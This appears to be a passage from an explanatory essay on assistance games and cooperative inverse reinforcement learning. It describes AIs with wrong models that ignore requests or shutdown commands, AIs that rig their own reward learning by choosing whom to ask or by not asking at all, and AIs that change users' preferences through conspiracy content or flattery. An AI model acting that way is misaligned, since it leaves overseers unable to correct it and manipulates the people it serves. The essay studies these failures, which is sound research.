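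Suppose the AI is considering a bakery subscription for the person. It thinks there is a 70% chance that this is worth 1 to them and a 30% chance that it is worth −1. Switching off is worth 0. If the person makes the right decision with probability q, the other options are worth:

act at once: 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4

let the person decide: 0.7 × q − 0.3 × (1 − q) = q − 0.3

If the person is always right, deferring is worth 0.7 and is clearly the best option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad.

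With a fallible person, the AI in this example should defer only if q is above 0.7, meaning the person is more reliable than its own best guess. At 95% confidence, it would need a person who is right more than 95% of the time. The incentive to defer therefore weakens as the AI learns. This is sometimes appropriate. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that, with people of limited rationality, the AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

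Questions also take up people's time. If we subtract 0.1 for the time a question takes, the threshold in the example rises from 0.7 to 0.8. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this calculation to language models. Its system, REVOIR, lists possible intentions behind a request, simulates the answers to a question, and asks only if the expected improvement in its action outweighs the burden of asking. A question has no value if its answer wouldn't change the action, even if it would remove a lot of uncertainty.

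On a household planning task, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It did about six points better than a system that always asked. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often answered without asking. Ordinary reasoning models adapted less well and asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased. The users were simulated by another language model, so the study doesn't show how well REVOIR predicts the answers of real people.

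### When the true reward is not on the AI's list

The case for deference assumes that the AI gives some probability to the person's true reward. Suppose the AI considers only price and walking distance, and assumes that people prefer lower prices and shorter walks. The café is more expensive and further away than the bakery, but the person asks for the café because a friend works there. No reward the AI considers makes the café the right choice, so the AI will treat the request as a mistake and go to the bakery, however often the person repeats it.

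In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if a person is not perfectly rational, an AI with a correct model can serve them better by inferring what they want than by obeying every order. But an AI whose model omits a feature the person cares about obeys less often than it should, so blind obedience may be better. Irrelevant extra features make the AI more obedient, so they recommend erring on the side of too many features.

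They also propose a warning sign. An AI that adopts the reward under which the person's orders are most probable should almost always follow the first order it gets. If it would often refuse first orders, its model is probably missing something, and it should become more obedient. This test can show that the model has left something out, like the friend at the café, but not what.

A wrong behavioural model can cause the same trouble even when the true reward is among the candidates. In the earlier example of the impatient person, an observer who assumed the wrong discount factor concluded that a bakery value of 0.83 was 77 times as probable as the true value of 1.5. If an AI with these beliefs can fetch breakfast from either place, it will let the person choose only if it expects them to choose correctly at least 96% of the time. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, it expects them to do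 so only 54% to 62% of the time, so it will ignore a request for the bakery and bring coffee.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed cases in which a programmer's error in the set of possible rewards removes the AI's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey argues that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module, rather than on an entire prior and reward model. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an AI using cooperative IRL shuts down properly. They include that the person never asks for shutdown unnecessarily and that the AI knows everything the person has observed. Neither is easy to guarantee, and the ability to shut down an AI matters most when it knows less than the person.

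### Can an AI solve these games at scale?

For years researchers could solve assistance games only in toy environments, because the AI has to plan over everything the person might want and everything they might do in response. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume that the person is rational. Even so, earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

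*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a Minecraft-like world of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both receive a reward of +1 for each block correctly placed or removed and −1 for each mistake.

An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, mostly learned to do nothing, since an assistant that doesn't know the plan usually puts blocks in the wrong place. AssistanceZero instead uses a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next moves, then chooses its actions from these predictions with a search algorithm like the one AlphaZero used for chess and Go. In tests with a simulated person, it built 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert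 helper built 3% and reduced them only to 241.

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. The players were impressed that it learned from corrections. After it built a wall too high and a player removed one block, it removed the rest of the row.

Laidlaw and colleagues put much of their work into the behavioural model. They trained one simulated person to be approximately Boltzmann-rational, but it predicted real players' actions very badly. It finished 99% of a house in ten minutes, while real players finished 80%. The best model combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions and finished 75%.

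This is good evidence that the computation is manageable, but the game avoids the problem of the missing reward. The researchers showed each player a blueprint, so the player knew exactly what to build, and they had trained the assistant on houses from the same collection. There is no comparable specification of what a person wants from life, and no collection of such specifications to train an assistant on.

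### Helping someone who is still finding out

Cooperative IRL assumes that the person knows θ. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues dropped that assumption in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019). In each round the person asks for one of several options, and the AI decides which one they get. The person then experiences the reward, which the AI never sees. The AI's choices therefore determine what the person can learn, and the person's next request is the AI's only evidence about that reward.

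If someone had stale bread on their first visit to a bakery and has gone to a café ever since, an AI can help by taking them to the bakery again. Chan and colleagues proved that if the person most often asks for whatever has been best on average so far, an AI can ensure that they eventually get the best option almost all the time. The AI makes them try every option occasionally, but less and less often, and otherwise chooses what they have asked for most. Without these trials, it could keep taking them to the café forever, even if the bakery is better.

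The person who learns best alone isn't always the easiest to help. Someone who repeats a choice after a good result and switches at random after a bad one never stops making mistakes when acting alone. But if results are only good or bad, the AI can infer from each request exactly how the last round went, so it can learn as fast as if it saw the rewards itself. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, such a person had a regret of 3.5 with help, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help. Across the strategies tested, those whose first five requests revealed more about the best option generally led to lower regret with help.

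The AI has to know that the person is learning. The table shows how much the AI's help changed the total reward over the 50 rounds.

| How the person learns | AI knows the strategy | AI assumes the person already knows the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best average so far, sometimes at random | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a good result, switches after a bad one | +3.75 | −1.97 |
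| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that are promising or little tried, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

An AI that treated learners as if they had finished learning made them worse off in four cases out of five. The loss in the last row of the middle column comes from imperfect training, since the AI could have avoided it by granting every request. An AI trained to help the first kind of learner also helped the next three, so it may not need to know a learner's exact strategy. All the learners were simulated, and their choices had no later consequences.

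### Steering what it learns

An AI that decides what a person experiences, or which questions to ask, can influence what it later concludes about that person. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows how an AI could gain from this. In its example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends, and success brings a reward of 10 as a banker but only 1 as a doctor. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child gets the most reward by asking the mother, and so chooses the answer instead of learning it.

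Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change which reward it expects to learn. They call it *uninfluenceable* if the reward depends only on facts that the agent can't change. A process that isn't riggable can still be influenceable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it may choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Either way, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the swap doesn't change which reward it expects to learn. But it will choose the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

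An experiment tested the career example in a small grid, where each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1 and the parents stood at different distances. It compared an ordinary learner with one that pursued the reward the mother would have named if the agent had gone straight to her. Both learners were scored as if the mother's answer were correct.

| Parents' answers | What the ordinary learner does | Its score | Score of the counterfactual learner |
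|---|---|---|---|
| Known: mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother to hear what it already knows | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Known: both "doctor" | Avoids asking and goes for the banker's money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unknown, and may differ | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Unknown, but the same | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second case, the ordinary learner could predict the answer, but its reward remained an even mixture of the two careers until it received the answer. That mixture was easier to satisfy. An AI with the same fault might avoid asking someone about a plan because it expected them to object.

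The counterfactual method works for any learning process. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to telling an AI to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had turned the AI on. The AI then gains nothing by writing the note itself. The drawback is that designers must define in advance what counts as asking and whose answer matters. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, which is a problem for anyone who wants the AI to stay open to correction.

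In theory, cooperative IRL gives the AI no reason to manipulate the person's feedback, because θ, the parameter describing what the person wants, is fixed before the AI acts. An AI that tricked the person into praising a café would only make its own estimate of θ less accurate. This protection disappears if the AI can change what the person wants.

### Preferences that the AI can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom an AI could turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob now rates being shown this content at −100, but once converted he would rate it at +100. If the AI maximises Bob's total satisfaction, as he rates it at each moment, converting him adds −100 at the first step and +100 at every later one, so the total is positive from the third step on. An AI that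 served only Bob's original preferences would not convert him. But if he already believed the conspiracies when the AI learned his preferences, it would keep him believing them even after he had begun to doubt them.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers to the question of which preferences an AI should serve, and found a serious weakness in each.

| Preferences the AI serves | Main weakness |
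|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Those the person has at the end | Rewards any change that the person ends up approving of |
| Those the person has at the start | Can lock them in, or make the later person miserable |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still push them elsewhere |
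| Those at each moment, with no influence on how they develop | May leave the AI almost nothing it can do |
| Those at the present step, ignoring the future | Less capable, and still open to tricks that work at once |
| One set that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to make that judgement |
| All possible ones: act only if none of them would prefer inaction | Often permits only inaction |

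The third row can fail someone like Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him into that life and keep him there. The sixth row corresponds to making the AI short-sighted, which removes its reason to spend time on influence that brings rewards only later. But clickbait brings rewards immediately, and a system that looked further ahead might avoid it because it loses users' trust. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to the second row, since raters judge an answer after the AI has had its chance to flatter or mislead them.

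The last row is the safest, and it gives the right result for Bob, which is to do nothing. But it would also forbid a tutor or a therapist from doing anything that some possible version of the person would object to. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers also fit a different story in which the influence seems desirable, so the mathematics alone can't determine which changes are legitimate. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage without a theory to help friends whose preferences are changing.

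The assistive bandit and Bob's case are hard to tell apart by observing behavior. Suppose an AI takes a newcomer to the bakery every morning for a month, and the newcomer then keeps going alone. They may have discovered that they like the bread, or the AI may have given them a habit. An observer who sees only the later trips can't tell which.
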